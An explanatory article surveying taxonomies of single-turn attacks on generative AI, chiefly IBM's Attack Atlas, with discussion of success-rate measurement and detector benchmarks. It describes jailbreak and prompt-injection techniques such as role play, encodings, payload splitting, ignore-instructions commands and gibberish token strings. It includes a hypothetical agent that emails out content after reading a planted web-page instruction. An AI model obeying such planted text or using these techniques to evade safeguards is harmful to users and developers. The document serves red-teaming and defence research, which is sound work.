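# Taxonomies of single-turn attacks in generative AI red-teaming

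## Red-teaming, single-turn attacks and what a taxonomy of them is for

Red-teaming a generative AI system means testing it by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Testers send inputs that a hostile user might send, examine the outputs, and report failures to the people who can fix them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2024), a survey of 129 papers, describes red-teaming as a controlled process that model developers typically run themselves. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of test items. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), an account of Microsoft's in-house red team, points out that such a set can measure only harms somebody has already defined. Red-teamers also look for new harms, and they often attack a whole product, not just the model inside it.

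Red-teamers have collected many tricks over a few years, and an attack taxonomy classifies them by how they work or what form they take. IBM's Attack Atlas (2024) is one example, limited to attacks that fit in a single message.

### The parts of a test

The target model is the model or application under attack. Several layers of protection may stand between the attacker and a harmful answer. The first is safety training. After the model has learned to produce text by training on a huge body of data, its developer trains it further to refuse certain requests. A company that builds an application on the model writes a system prompt, which is a set of plain-language instructions that precedes whatever the user types (for instance, that the model is a financial assistant and should be brief). Either party can also add a guardrail, a filter outside the model that blocks suspect inputs or outputs.

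The system prompt is a weaker barrier than it looks because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents it consults as one continuous text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many of these applications' security problems to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

Somebody then has to decide whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model. From the judge's verdicts testers compute the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeeded:

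ASR = (I(Q₁) + I(Q₂) + … + I(Qₙ)) / n

Here Q₁ to Qₙ are the attack prompts, and I is 1 when the judge rules that the model complied and 0 otherwise. If a tester sends 200 prompts and the judge counts 30 successes, the ASR is 30/200, or 15%.

The ASR depends heavily on the counting rule. In one experiment in *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) drew four responses to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. If every draw had an independent 15% chance of producing a harmful response, the expected ASR would be 15% with one draw per prompt and 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, with four, for the same model and prompts. Judges add further uncertainty. On 100 prompt–response pairs from the same study, human raters agreed with each other 83% of the time and with GPT-4 as judge 81% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid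 measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on ASRs that are not meaningfully comparable.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who wants an answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse, and so submits a modified prompt P′. If P is "[restricted request]", P′ might be the same request inside a piece of fiction or in a cipher. The attacker needs only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send messages and read replies, and doesn't have to know anything about the model's internals. Some attackers also use the weights of an openly released model to compute strings that trigger compliance, then try those strings on closed models. Bullwinkel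 and colleagues found that simple hand-written techniques often work as well as these computed strings, and sometimes better.

Direct prompt injection is user text that overrides the instructions the application's developer gave the model. The output may be harmless, as when a translation bot tells a joke instead of translating. Query access is enough for this attack too. Knowing the system prompt helps, and attackers who don't know it can try to guess it or make the model repeat it.

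In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions sit in outside material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The victim is often the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who sends an email with hidden text, so that an assistant summarising the inbox passes a malicious link to the inbox's owner. The scammer never talks to the assistant. The attack requires control over something the application will read and a fair guess at what the application does with it.

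Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, whereas NIST treats jailbreaks as one kind of "direct prompting attack". A useful distinction is that a jailbreak defeats a restriction on what the model may produce, while a direct injection defeats the application developer's instructions about the task, though one message can do both.

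### One message, several messages, tools

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a new detective novel, and the system prompt forbids it to name the murderer.

A single-turn attack consists of one message, and the judge evaluates only the response to it. For example, a reader might claim to be the book's editor, checking the final proofs, and ask the chatbot to confirm the murderer's name.

In a multi-turn attack, the reader spreads the attempt over a conversation and adapts to the replies. She asks which characters appear in the last chapter, then which of them has an alibi, then whether the gardener is still free on the final page, without ever asking directly for the culprit's name.

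Now the publisher turns the chatbot into an agent, a model that acts through tools, and lets it open web pages and send email. A stranger plants a line on a fan site telling any AI system that reads the page to mail the last chapter to a certain address. An innocent reader asks for a summary of the site, and the agent sends the email. The text of the reply may look perfectly normal, so a judge who reads only that text will miss the attack and has to check what the agent did. (A user can of course attack an agent directly as well.)

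The line between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is less clear in the literature than in this example. An attacker may send a prompt, revise it when it fails and try again in a fresh conversation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) classifies such iterative methods as multi-turn attacks. But the prompt that works is one message, and anyone can replay it without the history, so for classification it is a single-turn attack, even if it took many attempts to find. Testers like single-turn attacks in good part because they are easy to replay. Purpura and colleagues note that pipelines for these attacks are simple to build, but that the attacks have generally become less effective as safety training has improved.

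### How the attack works and what harm it aims at

An attack taxonomy classifies techniques regardless of the attacker's goal, while a hazard taxonomy classifies harms such as weapons advice, fraud or hate speech. The editor's ruse in the example above would work equally well for extracting a plot twist or something dangerous. NIST notes that techniques for getting around restrictions are often common to different kinds of misuse, which is why it could classify the techniques without specifying the misuse. Microsoft's red team makes a finer division, recording the technique, the weakness it exploits and the impact as separate entries.

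A test needs both classifications because a model's defences can vary between combinations. The figures below are invented. Each cell shows the number of successes in 20 attempts.

| | Fraud | Hate speech | Both hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Encoded text | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Both attacks | 16 of 40 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |

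Sorting the results only by attack makes role play and encoding look equally dangerous, and sorting them only by hazard makes the model look equally vulnerable on fraud and hate speech. Either way, the tester misses that attacks rarely succeed in two of the cells and often succeed in the other two. Testing only some of the combinations is worse. If the tester had tried role play only on hate speech and encoding only on fraud, the test would have included both attacks and both hazards but reported an ASR of 5%.

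### The jobs of a taxonomy

The most modest use of a taxonomy is to provide a shared vocabulary. The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives "establishing a common language" as its aim. A common language is needed because attack names have been used inconsistently. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) found that one earlier paper's "Direct Instruction Attack" was different from another's "Direct Injection Attack", and that "payload splitting" and "token smuggling" meant much the same thing.

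Testers can also use a list of categories as a checklist to find techniques they forgot. This is useful because people repeat themselves. Purpura and colleagues report that crowdsourced attacks tend to follow a few templates without widening coverage much. The checklist has to suit the target, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a small model may be unable to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and that testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste effort. A low ASR on those encodings would reflect the model's inability to read them rather than its safety.

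Testers can use a taxonomy to balance a test set as well as to check its coverage. A set with 900 role-play prompts and one prompt in each other category covers every category, but its overall ASR will be little more than the ASR for role play. Testers can instead fix the number of prompts in each category, or at least report each category's ASR separately.

Categories used for diagnosis have to correspond to something about why the model fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model accepting both images and text usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the same kind of instruction was written on an image. Because they had recorded the two routes separately, they could locate the weakness in the model's safety training for images.

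Developers choose a defence based on the type of attack they have identified. Computer-optimised attack strings usually look like gibberish, and developers commonly block them with a filter for improbable text, as Purpura and colleagues note. There is little reason to expect that filter to stop fluent role play. A defender wants categories that match defences, while a benchmark builder wants categories that judges can apply consistently, so no single tree of categories is likely to be best for both.

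### Early attempts, 2023–2024

Wei and colleagues started with why attacks work, and proposed that safety training fails in two ways. Under *competing objectives*, the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly conflicts with its training to refuse. An attacker can exploit this by, for example, demanding a reply in a form that leaves no room for a refusal. Under *mismatched generalisation*, the model has abilities from its broad general training that its narrower safety training didn't cover, so it can understand a request in an unusual encoding without recognising that it should refuse. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on over 96% of the prompts evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming.

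Wei and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or reversing one ingredient at a time. When they inverted the rules in an attack that discouraged refusals, GPT-4 gave no restricted answer to any prompt in the set. This is decent evidence that the attack depends on its specific instructions, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. The two proposed causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, also do not divide attacks cleanly. Asking for encoded *output* strengthened the encoding attack, which Wei and colleagues connect with the way a reply's opening steers the rest, the mechanism behind one of their competing-objectives attacks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure insufficiently understood. NIST nevertheless uses the two causes as headings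 for manual jailbreaks, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits mismatched generalisation with combinations of attacks that a model resists individually.

Schulhoff and colleagues built their taxonomy from earlier papers and the prompts submitted to their HackAPrompt competition, in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. Most challenges asked entrants to make an application print a harmless fixed phrase, which a program could check. The taxonomy lists 29 techniques and links them by two relations. One technique can be a *kind* of another, as typos are a kind of obfuscation, or a *part* of another. The second relation was needed because real prompts combine techniques. Almost all the injections in the data combined two or more instructions, so the category "compound instruction" does little to distinguish prompts.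 When the team had GPT-4 sort 1,000 prompts into the categories, its labels matched the team's about 75% of the time.

The contest rules also shaped the list. Since extra words after the target phrase counted as failure, one team padded its input until the model had room for only a few words of reply. This "context overflow" technique is far less useful to an attacker who wants a long answer. The contest also shows the usual problem with ASR, since the success rate was about 83% for prompts that competitors formally submitted and 7.7% for those they tried in the practice interface.

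*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which the team grouped into 131 communities and used to identify strategies such as deception and privilege escalation (persuading the model that it is in a mode with fewer limits). The sample reflects what people chose to post, which may differ from what determined attackers use, but it let the team follow attacks over time. Against the ChatGPT version of November 2023, 71% of the prompts had an ASR below 0.1. However, changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their ASR from 0.477 to 0.857, which suggests that the new safeguard detected familiar wording more than the technique itself. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) also sorted existing jailbreaks, and studied how 92 people went about writing jailbreaks.

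Samvelyan and colleagues turned the grid of attacks and hazards into a search procedure. Their archive combined ten attack styles with ten risk categories, giving 100 cells that each held one prompt. At every step, the program picked an existing prompt and a different cell, favouring cells where attacks were still weak. One language model rewrote the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style, the target model answered it, and a judge model compared that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that produced the more unsafe answer stayed in the cell. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts worked against two Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

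Those percentages cover only the prompts that survived a long selection, so they measure how much of the grid an attacker can eventually fill, not how often an attempt succeeds. The labels have a subtler weakness, because the program fixes a prompt's cell before writing it. Samvelyan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since they need no classifier to sort the result. But a prompt filed under "misspellings" is one that a model was told to write with misspellings, and it may succeed for some other reason. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps the same two axes and stores several prompts in each cell.

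## Attack Atlas: IBM's taxonomy of single-turn attacks

*Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf et al., 2024) arranges single-turn attacks in a tree with five main branches. Twelve of its thirteen authors worked at IBM Research, and the other was an intern there from Cambridge. The paper came out in September 2024 and appeared at a red-teaming workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The tree takes up only a small part of the paper. Most of the rest is about why companies that test chatbots get so little help from the research literature, and this complaint explains much about the tree.

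### What practitioners need

A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model usually has only query access to that model and a limited testing budget. Its test results go out of date quickly, because the chatbot's behaviour can change whenever the company edits the system prompt, fine-tunes the model or adds documents for it to consult.

Rawat and colleagues argue that academic red-teamers are working on a different problem from the one companies face. Researchers try to report the highest possible ASR, often on a narrow set of harmful requests (sometimes only 50), and tend to stop once an attack has worked. A company can assume that some attack will work, so it needs to know which attacks people are likely to try and how much damage they would do. The ASR is a poor guide to either. If a model answers a request for malware with nonsensical code, a judge may well count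 the response as a jailbreak, even though the code is useless to an attacker.

Some attacks require the model's weights and a lot of computing power, whereas anyone with a keyboard can try persuasion. Rawat and colleagues therefore advise testers to put likely and severe attacks first, though they add that regulation and ethics may still require checks for rare but severe ones. Their premise that real attackers prefer simple methods comes from Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues' *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), which is about machine-learning security in general. The premise is plausible for chatbots too, but *Attack Atlas* contains no count of attacks on deployed applications. Its tree also doesn't rank the families by likelihood or severity, so a company has to set its priorities using other sources, such as its own logs.

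Rawat and colleagues considered the existing taxonomies unsuitable for this audience. They call the attack styles in Rainbow Teaming too broad, a taxonomy of persuasion techniques too narrow, and the HackAPrompt list of Schulhoff and colleagues too detailed. The last complaint is slightly odd, since *Attack Atlas* has 23 lowest-level categories and HackAPrompt has 29 techniques. *Attack Atlas* is simpler because it groups its categories into five families, few enough for a tester to remember. Nearly every entry cites earlier work, so *Attack Atlas* is mainly an orderly summary of the literature up to 2024.

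### The five families

Rawat and colleagues describe what each kind of attack looks like but say less about why it works. Wei and colleagues propose two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which can explain many but not all of the categories. The example target is again the publisher's chatbot that must not name the murderer.

*Direct instructions* are plain requests. The reader asks who the murderer is and adds nothing to make the question more effective. This works if nobody has trained the model to refuse such a request, or if the developer's restriction is weak. Rawat and colleagues mention that a poorly protected application may reveal its system prompt to anyone who asks. Testers need the plain request as a baseline, because if it succeeds, the success of a more elaborate version doesn't show that the elaboration helped.

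*Encoded interactions* change how the request or the answer is written. This is the largest family, with ten categories at the lowest level. Several of them alter the spelling or language of the request:

- typos and misspellings;
- uncommon dialects and slang, which the tree groups together as "low resource" language because models have seen less of it in training;
- token smuggling, which puts the request into something like Morse code or numerical character codes.

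Other categories keep ordinary language but make the request harder to recognise. The attacker may replace sensitive words with pseudonyms, or turn the request into a puzzle whose solution is what they want. Payload splitting breaks the request into harmless-looking parts for the model to reassemble, and nesting embeds the request in another task.

Mismatched generalisation is a natural explanation for most of these attacks, since safety training may have covered little besides ordinary prose. A filter that looks for suspicious words can also miss them, because those words don't appear in the prompt.

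The last two categories in this family, which the tree groups as "output encoding", concern the answer instead. The attacker dictates a style for the response, or asks for it in another form, such as a data file or a Python script. The reader might ask for the novel's cast as a table with a column headed "guilty". The request may be in clear English, so difficulty in recognising it can't fully explain why these attacks work. Competing objectives seem more relevant, since a table has no obvious place for a refusal. *Attack Atlas* therefore puts attacks that probably exploit different weaknesses into one family.

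*Social hacking* places the request in a situation that makes compliance seem appropriate. The attacker may give the model a role to play, describe a hypothetical world in which the usual rules don't apply, or set the request in a historical period. The "persuasion" category covers arguments from psychology and social science that work on people. The reader who claimed to be the book's editor probably belongs under persuasion, since the tree's role-play category covers roles that the attacker assigns to the *model*. In the "detailed instruction" category, the attacker gives the model a long set of guidelines to follow.

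These attacks may work because models learn from human writing, where context changes what is acceptable to say. For example, a novelist can write a murderer's confession without being guilty of murder. Developers also want models to take part in fiction and follow detailed instructions, so they can't just train models to refuse every prompt with these features.

Some attacks in the family have less to do with social manipulation. In a "leading response" attack, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a few agreeable words. A refusal is then unlikely to follow, because the model produces text by continuing what is already there. Calling this effect of text prediction social engineering stretches the term. The tree also lists "ignore-instructions", a command to disregard earlier rules, as a kind of "virtualization", which means creating an imaginary scenario. But an attacker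 can give such a command without creating a scenario.

*Context overload* makes the prompt longer. The N-shot version puts examples of compliance before the real request. Models pick up patterns from examples well, so a user can show a model three product descriptions and get a fourth in the same style. If the examples show an assistant answering questions it should refuse, the model may continue that pattern too. The other two categories are repeated tokens (the units in which a model reads text, often words or parts of words) and irrelevant distraction, where the attacker surrounds the request with unrelated material. It's less clear why these would work. Rawat and colleagues write that excessive text can "predispose models to a vulnerable state", which restates the effect without explaining it.

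*Specialized tokens* are gibberish-like strings that an attacker adds to a request. They are usually found by a program that searches for characters that make the model more likely to comply. The best-known example is GCG, a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. This family has no sub-categories. The strings can be fragile because the search fits them to particular models. Rawat and colleagues note that updating a model has sometimes been enough to reduce the strings' ASR considerably.

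Finally, the tree has a "mixed technique" label for prompts that combine several of the above.

### What the tree does and doesn't classify

Rawat and colleagues classify prompts only by their syntax, form and meaning, regardless of whether a person or a program wrote them. They also leave out the harm the attacker wants to cause, and recommend using an attack taxonomy alongside a hazard taxonomy.

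This choice suits a company that wants to filter incoming messages. An input guardrail has to screen each message before the model answers, typically without information about how the message was produced. It can at least try to detect categories based on the text. Rawat and colleagues also point out that defenders want to block failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a classification that depended on the outcome would be of little use to them.

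The families also do not separate jailbreaks from prompt injections. A role-play prompt counts as social hacking whichever purpose it serves. Testers can decide which families are relevant by looking at what input their application accepts. Rawat and colleagues suggest that if it accepts only short English sentences, preparing for Morse code or context overload may be redundant.

Rawat and colleagues don't follow their own rule consistently. They describe specialized tokens as "often algorithmically designed", and their more detailed definition refers to an optimised array of strings. Both phrases describe how the text was produced. A tester who sees only the text can recognise gibberish but can't tell whether a program optimised it. Conversely, if an optimisation method produced a fluent piece of role play, the rule would require the tester to classify it as social hacking. The definition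 of a direct instruction has a similar problem because it mentions a request for harmful content, and someone has to decide what counts as harmful. A question about explosives may be an attack on a general chatbot but, as they observe, ordinary work for a defence organisation's assistant.

The tree also covers only one round of interaction. Rawat and colleagues call this a starting point and say the taxonomy should expand to multi-turn attacks and to attacks that combine text with images or other media.

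### Do similar prompts belong together?

Rawat and colleagues used 19 public datasets to support the families and to benchmark guardrails. Seven contain only harmless prompts, and the other twelve contain attacks or harmful requests. The team assigned each dataset to a family where it could.

| Family | Categories at the lowest level | Datasets with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | 1 | 5, and part of a sixth |
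| Encoded interactions | 10 | 0 |
| Social hacking | 8 | 4 |
| Context overload | 3 | 0 |
| Specialized tokens | 1 | 1 |

The remaining dataset, ToxicChat, got the label "multiple styles" because it contains several kinds of attack.

They then compared the wording of the prompts by cosine similarity. In the usual version of this method, an encoder (a model trained to represent text as numbers) turns each prompt into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. For two vectors a and b the similarity is

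cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and around 0 if they have nothing in common.

Rawat and colleagues report that prompts within a dataset were very similar to each other, while different datasets were quite dissimilar. When they combined the datasets by family, they observed "an improvement in intra-set similarity", and they take this as a sign that the families are useful. (The paper's appendix describes the scale the other way round, with higher values meaning *less* similar, as if the measure were a distance. The conclusion is the same in both places.)

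This is weak support. The list of labels has no dataset for encoded interactions or context overload, two families that together contain 13 of the 23 lowest-level categories. Specialized tokens have only one dataset, so combining datasets changes nothing there. If the grouping follows the list, it can test only whether the direct-instruction datasets belong together and whether the social-hacking datasets do.

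Whether the grouping is an improvement also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four large attack datasets of equal size have an average similarity of 0.6 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.2 between prompts from different ones. If a researcher pools all four, about a quarter of the pairs come from the same dataset, and the average similarity is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30. If she divides them into two groups of two, half the pairs within each group come from the same dataset, and the average rises to 0.40, whichever datasets she pairs. So if the datasets were already homogeneous, almost any grouping that kept them whole would look better than no grouping, and any grouping would look worse than the separate datasets, whose average is 0.6. To show that its five families are better than other groupings, *Attack Atlas* would have to compare them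 with random groupings of the same datasets or with a grouping by type of harm, and it reports neither comparison.

*Attack Atlas* also gives whole datasets a single label. It labels the jailbreak collection of Shen and colleagues "social hacking", and cites the same collection as the source for three different categories within that family: hypothetical scenarios, ignore-instructions and detailed instructions. The family label may be right for most of the collection, but the similarity comparison cannot show whether those three categories differ from each other, or whether two people would sort the prompts into them the same way.

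Even where the prompts in a family are similar, there may be other reasons for it. Rawat and colleagues mention that many samples in one dataset of ignore-instructions attacks open with nearly the same phrase, and worry that a classifier trained on them would learn the phrase instead of the attack. The same repetition would raise the similarity score. One of the datasets labelled "social hacking" comes from TAP, an automated method in which a language model writes attack prompts and repeatedly revises them. *MAD-MAX* (Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) found that for one harmful goal, all four of TAP's parallel attempts started with "Imagine you are". This makes the label look reasonable, but it also means that part of the similarity comes from the way one attack generator words its prompts.

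The measure may also be a poor match for the question. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK* that a generic sentence encoder arranges texts by meaning, including topic, which need not correspond to how an attack is constructed. It might place two requests about poison, one in a role play and the other in a puzzle, closer together than two role plays on different subjects. Damianakis and Psounis tested this on their own taxonomy of prompt injections by clustering attack templates without labels and comparing the clusters with the categories. When the encoder was instructed to represent how a prompt was built instead of what it requested, agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, and clearly better than without the instruction. A prompt's text therefore contains a good deal of information about the technique, and a similarity test of the *Attack Atlas* families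 could be worth doing with a more suitable encoder. The test would still compare only how attacks are written, and two attacks with similar wording may succeed for different reasons.

### Overlapping families and imitation conversations

Rawat and colleagues acknowledge that the families overlap. They write that specialized tokens can count as a form of encoding, and that extreme nesting or a very long social-engineering scenario may resemble context overload. Some overlap seems unavoidable because the families describe different aspects of a prompt. Context overload is largely about length, encoding is about written form, and social hacking is about the situation the prompt describes. A prompt has all three, so an attacker can easily write a long role play with misspellings.

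The "mixed technique" label covers prompts that combine techniques, but it doesn't record which ones, and that is the information a tester would most want. If 60 successful attacks are all labeled "mixed", the tester can't tell whether role play was present in all of them or in two. The label could cover a large share of real attacks. Damianakis and Psounis assigned thousands of records from public datasets to their own categories and found that attacks usually combine several techniques. Recording every technique in a prompt would preserve this information, although the tester would still have to find out which techniques mattered. Rawat and colleagues note that the elements behind a successful attack are hard to identify and may work only in combination.

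One category under social hacking also makes it less clear what "single-turn" means. In an "embedded conversation", the attacker writes a fictitious dialogue inside the prompt, in which a model agrees to a harmful request and provides the content. For instance, the reader might send the publisher's chatbot a script in which another chatbot reveals the endings of forty detective novels, followed by a question about this one. This is still a single-turn attack, although the text consists mostly of conversation. (It is also hard to distinguish from an N-shot attack, which *Attack Atlas* puts in a different family, since the forty answers are forty examples of compliance.)

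In an ordinary chat, the application normally sends the earlier messages back to the model along with each new one, so the model reads a transcript whether the conversation is real or embedded in a single message. However, applications usually mark where each speaker's turn begins, and an imitation inside the user's message may lack those marks or misplace them. More importantly, an attacker in a real conversation has to get the model to produce its side of the dialogue and can change her approach when it resists, while in an imitation she writes both sides in advance. Limiting a taxonomy to single-turn attacks therefore removes the chance to adapt to genuine replies, but a preceding conversation, real or invented, can still influence the answer. The source that *Attack Atlas* cites for this category describes a single-turn version of Crescendo, an attack originally spread over several turns.

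The boundary between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is also unclear for payload splitting. *Attack Atlas* classifies it as a form of encoding within one prompt, whereas *AttackEval* (2026) uses the same name for fragments spread over several turns. The ASRs for payload splitting in two test reports could therefore measure different things.

### From the paper into IBM's products

IBM has since added the families to its AI Risk Atlas, a separate project with a similar name. The AI Risk Atlas catalogues risks for companies that use AI, from hallucination to copyright and environmental damage. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, trace the catalogue to a white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board. They say IBM wanted a shared vocabulary, a way to find risks that nobody was measuring, and a resource for deciding which risks matter in a particular use. A company can go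 through the entries, plan for the risks that apply to it and document why the others don't.

In the March 2025 version of Bagehorn and colleagues' paper, the catalogue included prompt injection, jailbreaking, prompt leaking (extracting the system prompt) and prompt priming (supplying text that encourages the model to reveal similar text), but none of the five *Attack Atlas* families. In the July 2025 revision, they counted nine prompt attacks, including social hacking, and added a top-level category for agents. The catalogue now sorts risks by whether they originate in training data, inference (the model's use after training), output, non-technical matters or agents. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the same five divisions.

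The entries on IBM's website, last updated between May and July 2025, follow the wording of *Attack Atlas* very closely. *Context overload attack risk for AI* repeats the paper's sentence on that attack unchanged. The main change in *Encoded interactions attack risk for AI* is that the attack is said to make "the model" vulnerable instead of "the application", and *Social hacking attack risk for AI* has a similar substitution. *Specialized tokens attack risk for AI* differs by a few words.

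The direct instructions family changed more. Rawat and colleagues treat an instruction hidden in a website as a variant of this family, but IBM's catalogue has one entry for the plain version (*Direct instructions attack risk for AI*) and another for instructions in outside material (*Indirect instructions attack risk for AI*). This separation makes sense for a company because the two attacks reach an application by different routes. But it mixes classification by route with classification by form, since an instruction hidden in a website can also be in code or take the form of a role play.

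The catalogue also lists the families alongside older entries that already covered many of the same attacks. IBM illustrates prompt injection with a user who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by ordering it to ignore earlier ones. In the *Attack Atlas* tree, the same message is an ignore-instructions attack, which is a type of social hacking. It is also prompt leaking, because its purpose was to extract the system prompt. A company that counts incidents by catalogue entry would have to decide whether to record this as one incident or three.

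Rawat, Daly and Varshney are authors of both papers, so the adoption is not an independent endorsement and is doubtful evidence of the taxonomy's quality. The entries give the company names for the attacks, which was one of the catalogue's aims, but little help in deciding which to worry about first. All six give the same reason for concern, that the attack "can be used to alter model behavior and benefit the attacker".

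IBM's automated red-teaming tool, MAD-MAX, sorts known attack strategies into ten attack styles from Rainbow Teaming and an added one for persuasion. It doesn't use the five families from *Attack Atlas*, and the MAD-MAX paper doesn't cite *Attack Atlas*, although all seven of its authors had also worked on it. Schoepf and colleagues report that MAD-MAX jailbroke two commercial models on more of the test goals than TAP did, with fewer queries, but these results are no evidence for or against the five families.

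## Using attack categories to test and build detectors

A company that knows how an attack works might be able to choose a better detector for it, or tell a detector what to look for. In *Attack Atlas*, IBM's researchers ran existing detectors on several kinds of attack. A group at Sapienza University in Rome tried the second idea by giving a detecting model a taxonomy.

A detector can miss attacks, and it can also flag harmless prompts, so testers report two rates:

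true positive rate = attacks flagged / all attacks

false positive rate = harmless prompts flagged / all harmless prompts

Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that flags every message has a perfect true positive rate and is useless.

### Attempts and successes

Testers also have to decide what counts as an attack. An input guardrail can detect only whether a prompt is an attempted attack, and it should block failed attempts too. Rawat and colleagues point out that this makes it more restrictive than a filter that has to stop only successful attacks.

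Many jailbreak attempts don't work. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the reply is harmful, relevant to the attacker's goal and detailed enough to be useful. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about models that act in the physical world, therefore reports both a bypass rate and a hazard success rate. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is typically lower because the agent may fail to carry out an instruction that the guardrail let through.

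In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,440 jailbreak prompts to a small chat model behind their own guardrail. About 6.9% of the prompts got past the input check, and 4.9% went on to produce a jailbreak. Other detectors' scores can also change depending on whether they are tested on all attempts or only on successful ones. Llama Guard 4, a model that Meta trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, flagged 72.0% of all the attempts but only 64.8% of those that had drawn an unsafe answer from the unprotected model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 39.6% of all the attempts and 45.5% of the successful ones.

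### Which detector catches which attack

Rawat and colleagues measured attempts. They took 200 test prompts from each of their 19 datasets (presumably fewer where a dataset was too small) and ran five detectors on them:

- Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's model;
- Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft filtering service;
- Vicuna-7B, an ordinary chat model, whose refusals presumably counted as detections;
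- SmoothLLM, which makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt to see whether a chat model then refuses;
- BERT, a small language model that the team trained to separate attacks from harmless prompts.

The table gives the true positive rates for eight of the twelve datasets that contain attacks. All the detectors are old, but the pattern is still instructive.

| Dataset | *Attack Atlas* family | Llama Guard 2 | Azure | Vicuna-7B | SmoothLLM | BERT |
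|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Behaviours | Direct instructions | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| MaliciousInstruct | Direct instructions | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Direct instructions | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Jailbreak Prompts | Social hacking | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Gandalf | Social hacking | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
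| SAP | Social hacking | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| TAP | Social hacking | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| GCG | Specialized tokens | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Llama Guard 2 caught 98% of the plain harmful requests in the Harmful Behaviours dataset but only 3% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected online. Azure's filter caught 1% of the plain requests and 79% of the jailbreak prompts.

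The two products' scores probably differ because they detect different things. Llama Guard 2 classifies content, so it should react to a request for something dangerous. Azure's service has a separate function for detecting jailbreaks, which IBM's researchers used in a later benchmark. If they also used it in 2024, the filter was checking for signs of an attack style, which a plain request lacks. The Gandalf results fit this explanation. The dataset comes from an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password, so its prompts are full of manipulation but contain no dangerous requests. This explanation is an inference from the scores, as *Attack Atlas* doesn't test why the detectors differ.

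The "social hacking" label is a poor predictor of how well either detector performs. Llama Guard 2 and Azure each did well on the two datasets in the family where the other did badly, though their averages over all four were similar (0.47 and 0.42). A company that ran both and blocked anything either one flagged would have caught at least 78% of the attacks in each dataset, with a false positive rate of no more than about 3% on any of the harmless datasets. To discover this, it would need to know whether a prompt contains a dangerous request as well as which family it belongs to. SAP and TAP prompts have harmful goals, which probably explains why Llama Guard 2 caught most of them. Azure's near-zero scores on the same prompts suggest that it recognised certain familiar kinds of jailbreak rather than manipulation in general.

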